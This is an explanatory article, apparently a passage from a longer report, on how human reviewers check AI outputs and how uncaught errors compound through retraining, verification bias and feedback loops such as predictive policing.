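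Those suggestions were unusually accurate, matching the experts' labels for 97% and 94% of the test tweets, but the test tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to train the model. On tweets held back from training, the model was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided students. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from suggestions that are nearly always right, but gives little evidence about the effect of a model's ordinary output. The researchers had to drop one student for accepting almost every suggestion in less than a second. Nobody else took less than seven seconds, so logged response times can at least help identify reviewers who do not read at all.

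### Marking where the model is unsure

Reviewers have limited attention, and a model can sometimes estimate where its errors are likely. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing reviewers these estimates, using pictures from car cameras. A model had drawn a box around each object, and 120 people adjusted the boxes. Half saw plain boxes, while the others saw boxes with borders coloured from blue to red, where red meant the model was unsure of the box's position.

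The researchers scored each box against a carefully drawn one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The model's boxes scored 86.9% on average. People raised this to 88.3% with plain boxes and 89.0% with coloured ones, so the colours increased their contribution by about half. People also worked 7% faster with the coloured boxes. Both gains are statistically fragile. The improvement in quality was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the model's initial boxes, except on the harder pictures, and one of the two speed tests fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

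The colours had a much clearer effect on which boxes people edited. People who saw plain boxes tended to adjust the high-confidence ones, which were mostly fine, and leave the low-confidence ones alone. The colours reversed this pattern, and people edited low-confidence boxes more and high-confidence boxes less than the plain-box group did.

Reviewers save time by leaving confident boxes alone when the boxes are right, but a reassuring colour may lead them to miss an error when the model is confident and wrong. The colours in this experiment also applied only to the box's position, so a well-placed box around a cyclist could have had a blue border even if the model had labelled the cyclist as a tram.

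Whether marks help depends on how many of the errors they cover. Suppose a batch contains 50 errors, and reviewers catch half of them when nothing is marked, but catch 80% of the errors in marked items and 20% of those in unmarked items when some items are marked.

| Errors in marked items | Errors in unmarked items | Caught without marks | Caught with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 25 | 28 |
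| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 | 22 |

At these rates, marks help only if they cover more than half of the errors. A model that has learned to read the wrong column may assign high confidence to 869, and a developer who uses the model's uncertainty to place the marks will direct reviewers away from that table.

### Giving the arguments on both sides

A reviewer who sees one answer with one reason has little to compare it with. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal posts, arguments for and against applying several laws helped people resist wrong advice. The arguments helped most when the wrong law was closely related to the right one.

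When the help was wrong, the researchers argued more strongly for the wrong law and played down the others, which makes the result more impressive. But the single suggestion was already highlighted among the options, while the display with arguments highlighted nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing an easy-to-accept default, which would take much less work than writing arguments for every option.

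The arguments took time to read. When the help was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments, compared with 204 seconds with a single suggestion. Two trained coders also rated the reasons that participants wrote for their choices, and found no reliable difference between either kind of help and no help. An organisation that collects such reasons as training data should not assume that they are better just because more of the verdicts are right.

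### Choosing the reviewers

The emissions experiment suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. A week before the task, Prolific participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative views rejected more proposals, caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. The link held when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

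Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. Fewer people than expected came back for the task, so the researchers filled the remaining places with newcomers. The newcomers performed like the people who were more favourable to AI, so a firm that hires whoever is available may get reviewers who are relatively trusting of AI. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait associated with scepticism, such as greater care with detail, could explain the difference in performance.

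The high error rate also raised the sceptics' scores, because people who reject more tend to score well when four proposals in seven are wrong. For example, a sceptic who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct proposals would be right 70% of the time on the seven scored tables. An enthusiast who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct proposals would be right 66% of the time. If only 5% of the proposals were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 74% of the time. A firm that can pay someone to recheck the rejected items should still prefer the sceptic, who lets fewer errors through.

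Beck and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' attitudes in advance and picking a varied group, rather than only sceptics. Where that is impractical, they suggest recruiting many people from different backgrounds. They also note that AI researchers tend to view AI favourably, and so may overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems. For errors of definition, knowledge of the subject is probably a better criterion than attitude, but the experiment used only crowdworkers and could not test this.

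## How does a confirmed error grow from one round of training to the next?

A model trained on errors that reviewers accepted may repeat them, and it will also make new ones. Reviewers then miss some of both. Over many rounds, the error rate can level off or keep climbing, depending largely on how many errors reviewers catch.

### The arithmetic of repeated review

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real system. Suppose a firm trains each new model only on the previous model's outputs, after people have reviewed them. Reviewers who reject a wrong output replace it with the right answer, and reviewers who reject a right output replace it with a wrong one. As before, e is the model's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Two more quantities describe the training:

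- b is the error rate the model would have even with perfect labels, for instance because some tables are hard to read.
- k measures how strongly the model learns errors in its labels. If k is 1, each percentage point of wrong labels adds one point to the next model's error rate. If k is 0, wrong labels do no harm.

After review, the wrong labels consist of the errors that reviewers missed, e(1 − c), and the right outputs that they spoiled, (1 − e)f. Together these make f + e(1 − c − f), so

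next error rate = b + k[f + e(1 − c − f)].

Suppose b is 10%, k is 1, and reviewers catch half of the errors and raise no false alarms. The first model learns from perfect labels and is wrong 10% of the time. Reviewers leave 5% of its outputs wrong, so the second model's error rate is 10% + 5% = 15%. They leave 7.5% of that model's outputs wrong, so the third model's error rate is 17.5%. Each increase is half the previous one, and the rate approaches 20%.

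The error rate stops changing when the next rate equals the current one. Setting both to e and solving gives the resting point:

resting error rate = (b + kf) / (1 − k(1 − c − f)).

| Catch rate | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 12% | 12.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 24.4% | 29.5% | 50% |
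| 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | never |

With a catch rate of zero, the error rate rises by ten percentage points a round until every output is wrong, yet the firm would still record an acceptance rate of 100%. Improving the catch rate helps more when it starts low. Raising it from 20% to 50% lowers the error rate's resting point by 30 percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 80% lowers the resting point by 7.5.

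False alarms do a lot of damage because most outputs are right. With a catch rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the resting point from 20% to 27%. A firm can reduce this damage by throwing rejected outputs away instead of replacing them, which gives a resting point of about 25% under the same assumptions. But if reviewers raise no false alarms, throwing outputs away is slightly worse than correcting them (23% against 20%), because the missed errors make up a larger share of the smaller dataset.

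The value of k depends on the kind of error. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out in training, so their k is low. With k at 0.5, the resting point in the main example falls from 20% to 13%. A model learns a repeated mistake much more reliably, and training can even exaggerate a pattern in the labels. In the RLHF example, a 60% leaning among raters became a 98% leaning in the model. The error rate levels off only if k(1 − c − f) is below 1. If k were 2, reviewers who caught half of the errors could not stop the growth.

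### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers caught 82% of misspelt digits but only 31% of values that broke the definition. Suppose a model trained on perfect labels makes each kind of error 5% of the time. With k at 1 and no false alarms, misspelt digits settle at 6% and definition errors at 16%, a total of 22%. Using the average of the two catch rates in the formula would give less than 18%. Over the rounds, the share of all errors that reviewers catch falls from 57% to 45%, even though they are as good as ever at catching each kind, because the errors they find hardest to catch make up a growing share of the total.

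The formula also holds b, c and f constant. In practice, developers improve their models in ways unrelated to review, and they rarely train on reviewed outputs alone. Users complain about some errors, and reviewers may get better or worse as they work with the machine.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Much of the published work on these loops concerns hospitals, where a prediction can change the outcome that later becomes its label. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes it and offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The death is recorded accurately, so an auditor would find nothing to correct, and the next model learns from the record that similar patients die.

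Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. They set each model's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 20% of the survivors at the start, then updated the models on successive batches of patients. Whenever a model wrongly flagged a survivor and the simulated clinician trusted it, the program changed the patient's label to a death.

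These settings are harsh. Of 1,000 patients, 900 survive, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them. If clinicians always trust it, the new data contains 180 survivors wrongly recorded as deaths and only 100 real deaths. With complete trust, the share of survivors wrongly flagged kept rising with further updates. A model trained only on records from 1996 and 1997 outperformed one updated every year. Without the feedback loop, the old model did much worse than the updated one. A hospital can't avoid the problem just by never updating its model, because patients and treatments change.

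In one test, the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of accuracy, stayed level while false predictions of death multiplied. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The model still ranked the patients in much the same order, but the cut-off moved so that more survivors scored above it.

In another version of the simulation, clinicians trusted the model less as its rate of false predictions on the original data rose. This slowed the feedback loop considerably for one type of model but not for another. The second type's cut-off shifted in a way that made it look better on the original data, so the simulated clinicians trusted it more.

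The decline was worst when the model was updated on only the latest batch of data, and including the original records slowed it. Earlier research on data from the same hospital had recommended retraining on the past year alone, because this adapted fastest to a new records system, but it was one of the worst policies when the feedback loop was present. The best remedy that Adam and colleagues tried was to leave out every new patient whom the model had flagged, even though this discards real deaths along with false ones.

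They describe the study as a worst-case analysis, and no real clinician took part. Their later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), extended the simulation to data on income and credit risk. With the cut-off that scored best at launch, the models wrongly flagged 19% of the negative cases in the hospital data, 12% in the income data and 36% in the credit data. A stricter cut-off, which wrongly flagged 9% of the negative cases in the hospital data, made the hospital model slightly less accurate at first but better on average after 2002.

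The 2022 simulations also included a rough equivalent of human review. One model began by wrongly flagging 20% of survivors, and half of those errors, picked at random, never reached the labels. A second model began by wrongly flagging 10%, and all of its errors reached the labels. The two produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated much less. Adam and colleagues explain that random corrections remove errors of every kind, whereas a stricter cut-off removes only the borderline ones. Real reviewers mostly catch the obvious errors rather than a random selection, so they will probably help less than the random corrections did in this simulation.

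Networks with more layers deteriorated more when the initial rate of false predictions was high, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. In the illustration, they would have a higher k. The paper also notes that the silent trials hospitals use to test models before deployment can't reveal a loop. In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians don't see the predictions and so can't act on them.

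Evidence from working systems is scarcer and less dramatic. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a model called CHARTwatch warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. If staff respond to a correct warning and prevent the deterioration, the record shows none, and a model retrained on that record would learn that the warning signs were harmless. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive warnings. Clinicians agreed with 30, disagreed with 34 and had already expected the other 36.

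The researchers then simulated retraining, and in the version closest to the real system, a warning saved the patient 10% of the time. They concluded that any single retraining of CHARTwatch would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up over time. The damage was probably small because clinicians often disagreed with the model and its warnings seldom changed what happened. Leaving patients who had a warning and then did not deteriorate out of the retraining data may help.

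House prices may offer another real case. Adam and colleagues (2022) cite a study by Malik (2020) of the Zestimate, the price estimate that the property website Zillow publishes for each home. Malik found that the Zestimate amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices when it had overestimated them.

### Why the failure can look like success

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe repeated training more generally. They follow the whole distribution of the data instead of a single error rate, and write each round as

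next data = D(current data),

where D covers everything that happens in one round: drawing a training sample, fitting the model, showing its predictions to users and mixing those predictions into the data. Their main theorem can be applied to the residuals, the gaps between the model's predictions and the recorded values. It gives conditions under which the residuals shrink towards zero or spread out without limit. In a simple example, the residuals in round t are the original ones divided by t, so a typical gap of 5 falls to 0.5 by the tenth round.

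Shrinking residuals, normally a sign of improvement, may occur here only because the recorded values include the model's earlier predictions. According to the paper, this happens when people use the predictions heavily and follow them closely. The reviewers with a catch rate of zero are an extreme case, since the labels they approve always match the model's output. Spreading residuals correspond to the error amplification that Adam and colleagues describe. A developer can't determine from the theorem which of the two will happen in a particular system, so someone has to measure how the residuals change from round to round. Experiments on two artificial datasets agreed with the theorem's predictions.

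Trust can also delay the discovery that a model is failing. Because treatment changes the outcome, a hospital checking a risk model has to compare its predictions with what happens to patients who get no extra treatment. If clinicians treat everyone rated high-risk by the model, almost no untreated high-risk patients remain to check. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) simulated three groups of clinicians in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*: those who ignored the model, those who treated patients in proportion to the predicted risk, and those who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

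When the model erred mainly for high-risk patients, the most trusting clinicians delayed the alarm substantially. When it erred equally for the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients, trust made little difference and may even have brought the alarm forward, because the untreated low-risk patients revealed the fault. A hospital therefore needs some idea of where its model is likely to fail. One remedy from earlier work, mentioned by Feng and colleagues, is to withhold the model's advice for a random group of patients where this is ethical.

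Retraining also delayed the alarm, by a median of 80 patients after a large change. The delay was partly a good sign, because after a smaller change, retraining often corrected the model before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm. In a test on real surgical records from the COVID-19 pandemic, a fixed model for predicting nausea after surgery set off the alarm, while a continually retrained model's risk estimates stayed accurate. Retraining can thus repair a model if the model has not altered the outcomes it learns from.

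### When the machine changes its reviewers

So far the reviewers have stayed the same while the model got worse. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how people change, using experiments with 1,401 participants. The first experiment began with 50 people who each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

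The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it exaggerated their lean, classifying 65% of new sets as "more sad". To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on other labels. In this table, the lean is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceed 50%.

| Training labels | Labels wrong | Lean in labels | Network wrong | Lean in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
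| True answers | 0% | 0 | 4% | 1 |
| True answers, 3% switched to "more sad" | 3% | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| People's answers | 37% | 3 | 34% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The network exaggerated the lean toward "more sad" only when the labels were also noisy. If labels are random but 53% of them are "more sad", a network is right most often by always answering "more sad", and this one did. The network trained on people's answers was wrong slightly less often than the people were, but its lean was five times as large, which would not show in the error rate alone. Reviewers whose mistakes look random can still pass on a small shared lean, and the noise in their labels makes the model more likely to magnify it.

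New participants then judged 300 sets with the network's help. They gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Other groups saw answers from people instead, and the researchers misled some groups about the source of the answers. The middle column gives the share of "more sad" answers before participants saw any advice on that set.

| Real source / what participants believed | Own "more sad" answers, first block to last | Changed answer when the source disagreed |
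|---|---|---|
| AI / AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI / person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People / AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People / people | no reliable change, average 51.5% | 11% |

People deferred more often when they believed they were dealing with an AI, whether or not they were. The network's answers also had a larger and more consistent bias, which contributed to the effect. Participants learned this bias even though they always answered first, so they were not merely copying, and judging first does not protect against this kind of gradual learning.

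The study covered only one round of the loop, since Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the altered answers. Participants also had little information to judge by, because they saw the 12 faces for half a second and couldn't look again, unlike a reviewer who can reread the emissions table.

If reviewers absorb a model's errors, their catch rate falls from one round to the next. Suppose the catch rate in the main example starts at 50% and drops by ten points each round. After four rounds of retraining, the error rate is 28.6%, compared with 19.4% if the catch rate had stayed at 50%.

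An accurate machine has the opposite effect. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors as large as the biased one's. After 30 rounds with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were too high by 2.7 points on average, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects grew in longer sessions with only one algorithm. The random algorithm caused no reliable change. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

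Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial-grade system, Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. People who looked at these images became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, but people who looked at abstract patterns did not.

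### After the machine has gone

People can keep making an AI's errors after it stops advising them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had received bad advice on images of cells later made the same mistakes without the AI. According to Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, those who had worked with an AI prone to false positives tended to make false positives on new images. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard, told the magazine that the study had very limited implications for physicians because it involved neither medical professionals nor approved software.

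*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites one piece of evidence about professionals, a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024) in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings could prevent people from taking on an AI's bias. In their first experiment, 175 students classified 60 images of cells with advice from a similarly biased AI, which was wrong about ten of them. They then classified 25 images without its advice. Some students had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others had read that 80% were correct, and the rest had read nothing about its accuracy.

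During the second half of the assisted work, students who had read the 20% figure made fewer of the AI's mistakes than students who had read nothing. After the AI was removed, the groups no longer differed reliably, mainly because the uninformed students quickly improved. The groups were also similar on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where they followed the AI's earlier bias between 45% and 54% of the time. This experiment supports using warnings to reduce copying, but gives little evidence that they prevent lasting bias. The uninformed students had also noticed that the AI made mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the estimates of students who had received a figure.

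In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased reduced the bias that people took on. In a third, with 243 people, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI advice still made more errors than people who had worked without the advice. In all three experiments the unaided phase came directly after the assisted one, so they can't show whether the bias lasts for weeks.

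### Models trained on model output

A developer can also train a model directly on another model's writing, without involving people. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, studied this with peer review, in which researchers judge whether a paper deserves publication. They trained an open language model on reviews from 2018 to 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four successors on different mixtures of its reviews and the official ones, and had each review the same 2,000 papers, which they had kept out of all training.

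| Share of AI-written reviews in training | 0% | 33% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers given a rating of 3 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Papers given a rating of 6 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Average difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.142 |

Low ratings became much rarer, and weaker papers increasingly received a 5 or a 6. Three reviews that the model wrote separately for the same paper also became about 11% more alike. An editor who treated their agreement as confirmation would become more confident without good reason. Most of the change in ratings appeared when AI-written reviews made up only a third of the training data.

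Yet the successor trained entirely on AI-written reviews matched the official recommendations almost as often as the one trained on official reviews (72.5% against 74.6%). A developer watching only that figure would see a small loss and miss the narrowing of opinion. Han, Hu and Zhang reach a related conclusion about online shops and video services in a theoretical paper, *LLM Biases* (2026). When customers follow an AI's suggestions and the platform retrains on their choices, the recommendations can become concentrated on fewer products, and the rarely chosen ones can disappear first.

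In the peer-review study, fresh human reviews also undid most of the damage from one bad round of training. Ho and colleagues trained another generation from two of the successor models, one whose earlier training data included no AI-written reviews and one whose data was a third AI-written. The two lines ended up with broadly similar variety when this last round used only official reviews, but the line with earlier exposure became more uniform than the other when the round used AI-written reviews again. The researchers also tried adjusting the affected model's internal activity while it wrote, which restored some of the variety across papers but made reviews of the same paper even more alike.

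Keeping the original data can also help. Ho and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Fu and colleagues (2025), which found that models trained on both real and generated data can avoid some or all of the decline in certain settings. The illustration shows one reason. If a share h of the training labels is known to be correct, only the remaining 1 − h can carry errors forward, so k in the formula becomes k(1 − h). With half of the labels correct, the resting point is 20% even if reviewers catch nothing, whereas errors would otherwise grow endlessly. If reviewers catch half of the errors, it is 13%.

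But original labels offer less protection as their share of the data shrinks, which happens when a firm keeps adding reviewed outputs to a fixed set of originals. Ten thousand original labels are half of a dataset of 20,000 but a tenth of a dataset of 100,000. To keep the protection, a firm has to keep collecting independent labels.

When people select outputs, they protect the data in a similar way, by letting a smaller share of errors through. The half-corrected hospital model supports this, although its corrections were random.

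Accuracy can rise while a bias gets worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) followed an image classifier through 90 rounds as its dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 examples. Accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model supplied 50% of the labels and by 1.6% when it supplied 80%. But the model also labelled more and more images as dogs, and this increase was faster when it supplied more of the labels. On average, the additional data improved accuracy more than the wrong labels reduced it, so a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen steady progress in both cases.

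## What is missed when people check only what the machine flags?

In fraud detection, medical screening and content moderation, there are usually too many cases for people to check them all, so software flags the suspicious ones and people review only those. Even a reviewer who catches every false alarm can't correct the cases the software missed, because no one reviews them.

### Perfect reviewers, wrong records

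Suppose an insurer uses a model to screen 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 300 claims, 150 of them fraudulent. Investigators check all 300 and make no mistakes. The insurer pays the other 9,700 claims and records them as honest.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Unflagged, recorded as honest | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
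| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The insurer knows of 150 frauds, and the model flagged all of them. Its recorded sensitivity, the share of positive cases it finds, is therefore 100%. But there were actually 200 frauds, so its true sensitivity is 75%. The missed frauds barely change the model's overall accuracy, which is 98.5% according to the records and 98% in reality.

The 50 missed frauds enter the next training set labelled as honest. They make up a quarter of the frauds in that set but only about one in 200 of the unflagged claims, so a manager who spot-checked 100 unflagged claims would have a 60% chance of finding no fraud. If the missed frauds are mostly of one kind, such as small claims for stolen phones, the next model learns to classify such claims as honest.

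In *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) simulated a similar problem with online filters that learn from the items they show people. The filter rated some relevant items as probably irrelevant and might therefore hide them. These made up 4% of relevant items in one simulation and 75% in another that used real ratings.

Verification bias is the error in measured accuracy that arises when people check only some cases, usually those the machine flagged. Researchers first described it for medical tests, where doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal scan. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

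### Sampling the unflagged cases

The insurer can estimate how many frauds the model misses by checking a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checks 970 of the 9,700, it should find about 5 of the 50 missed frauds. Since it checked one claim in ten, it multiplies 5 by ten to estimate that the model missed about 50. Adding the 150 frauds found among the flagged claims gives a total of about 200, and so an estimated sensitivity of 75%.

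An estimate based on only five missed frauds is imprecise. Each missed fraud has a one in ten chance of landing in the sample, so the investigators have less than a one in five chance of finding exactly five. About nine times in ten, they will find between two and eight. They would estimate a sensitivity of 88% if they found two and 65% if they found eight.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this design, in which people check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. The table applies the formulas to the insurer, assuming that each sample contains the expected number of frauds.

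| Unflagged claims checked | Frauds found | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 970 | 5 | 57% to 87% |
| 1,940 | 10 | 63% to 84% |
| 3,880 | 20 | 68% to 81% |

If the investigators checked 970 claims and found no fraud, the interval would still allow for up to 34 missed frauds. The random sample also takes far more checks per fraud found, at one fraud for every 194 claims compared with one for every two flagged claims. The sample improves the estimate far more than it improves the training data, since 45 of the 50 missed frauds keep their wrong labels.

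Lawyers face the same difficulty when a company has to hand over the documents relevant to a lawsuit. They use software to find the likely ones, then sample the discarded documents to estimate "elusion", the share of them that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review (2021)* describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

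That margin does not apply to recall, the lawyers' word for sensitivity. Suppose the lawyers have found 20,000 relevant documents and discarded a million, and 24 of the 2,399 documents sampled from the discarded million, or 1%, are relevant. The margin on a share that low is only about 0.4 percentage points, but 0.4% of a million is 4,000 documents. The lawyers have therefore missed between 6,000 and 14,000 relevant documents, so recall is between 59% and 77%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show (2021)* makes this criticism and concludes that such samples may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

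### Weighting by the chance of a check

A fraud from the one-in-ten sample counts as ten because nine similar claims went unchecked for each one that investigators saw. The general rule, which statisticians call the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, is to count each positive case as

1 / (the chance that someone would check it).

The investigators check every flagged claim, so each of the 150 frauds among those claims counts once, and the estimate is 150 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 200.

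The rule also works when some claims are more likely to be checked than others. Suppose the insurer suspects that most missed frauds scored just below the cut-off. It checks half of the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged claims and one in 20 of the other 8,700, or 935 in all. If it finds 15 frauds in the first group and one in the second, it has missed about 15 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 50. An analyst who ignored the unequal chances would scale up the 16 frauds in 935 claims to all 9,700 and get 166.

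Concentrating the checks helps only if the scores predict where the misses are. In simulations where the scores predicted misses strongly, Tang and colleagues reduced the typical error by about 4%, but the gain was inconsistent on real hospital records. A small pilot can also show whether the flagged or unflagged records need more checking. *Who Is the Regression About? (2026)* reports an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by Qwen, a language model. The audit estimated 22 misses for every false positive, so the method directed the next checks to the unflagged records.

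Analysts can apply similar corrections to checks that were not random. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients are scanned for cancer. Biopsies of 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans find 50 cancers, and biopsies of 40 of the 400 with normal scans find 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. If patients without biopsies have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the sensitivity is 57%.

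Like the insurer's figure, the corrected figure can change a lot with a single case. The estimate would be 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer, and 77% if they had found two.

It also depends on three assumptions:

- Every kind of case has some chance of a check. No weight can make up for a group that nobody looks at.
- Among cases with the same weight, the decision to check does not depend on the true answer.
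- The check itself gives the right answer.

A properly drawn random sample satisfies the first two conditions by design, but ordinary records often don't. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they looked ill, cancer is probably less common among the other 360, and the correction overestimates how many cancers the scan missed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* raises the same problem with judges, who may act on information that the records leave out.

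Tang and colleagues tested the random design on breast cancer patients whose charts they had already reviewed in full, so they knew the true answers. An algorithm had found 67.9% of the recurrences within five years. They drew 500 random samples of 175 unflagged charts and used each to estimate the algorithm's sensitivity. The estimates averaged 69.4%, close to the truth, but the middle 95% of them ran from 56% to 85%. A hospital would normally draw only one such sample, so its estimate could be off by more than 10 percentage points.

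### Answers that depend on a decision

Sometimes the true answer becomes known only if someone makes a particular decision. Researchers call the resulting data selective labels. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends the money. It sees its mistakes in lending as defaults, but it never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. The hidden errors here are false alarms, meaning good applicants judged too risky. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels (2024)* lists other examples from child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

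De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selective labels often fail, even when the records contain everything relevant that the decision-makers knew. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to help fill in missing labels. This is sensible where experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will include it.

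Developers of medical models often record untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, study what happens when doctors test some groups of patients less than others at equal risk. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick people in one group and 50 in the other. The recorded disease rate would be 8% in the first group and 5% in the second. A model trained on these records will tend to underestimate the second group's risk, and doctors who rely on it to decide whom to test will miss more of that group's sick patients.

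Random checks are harder to arrange here, because a hospital can't perform invasive tests on people who seem well just to improve its statistics, but it can follow them over time. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether any sign of a clot appeared later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a weaker check on negative results can make a test look better than it is.

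Missing tests can also distort a model's inputs. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated adding laboratory results to a model that ranks emergency patients by their risk of admission. The new model's list of the riskiest 20% included more admitted patients overall. But it included only 4.2% of admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained without laboratory data. Setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without results reversed most or all of this loss.

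### Predictive policing

In the 2010s, some American police forces used software to predict where crime would happen. Officers find crime only where they go, so the streets the software doesn't select can go unchecked, like the insurer's unflagged claims.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but areas around two largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing vendor, on the police records. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated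 drug use was similar.

To study feedback, researchers added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm would have sent officers, then fed the new totals back in. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest of the city. The police records were real, but the patrols and the extra 20% were simulated, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions.

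*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained feedback loops with an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. In the simplest version, each day goes as follows.

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the only officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

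Let p be the share of red balls, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or B turns up a crime. The chance of adding a red ball is p × a, and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − p) × b. The mix of balls therefore depends on where the officer went as well as where the crime was. If the two areas have equal crime, the final split depends on the starting balls and on luck, so it doesn't show that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the visits, although it has only 52% of the crime.

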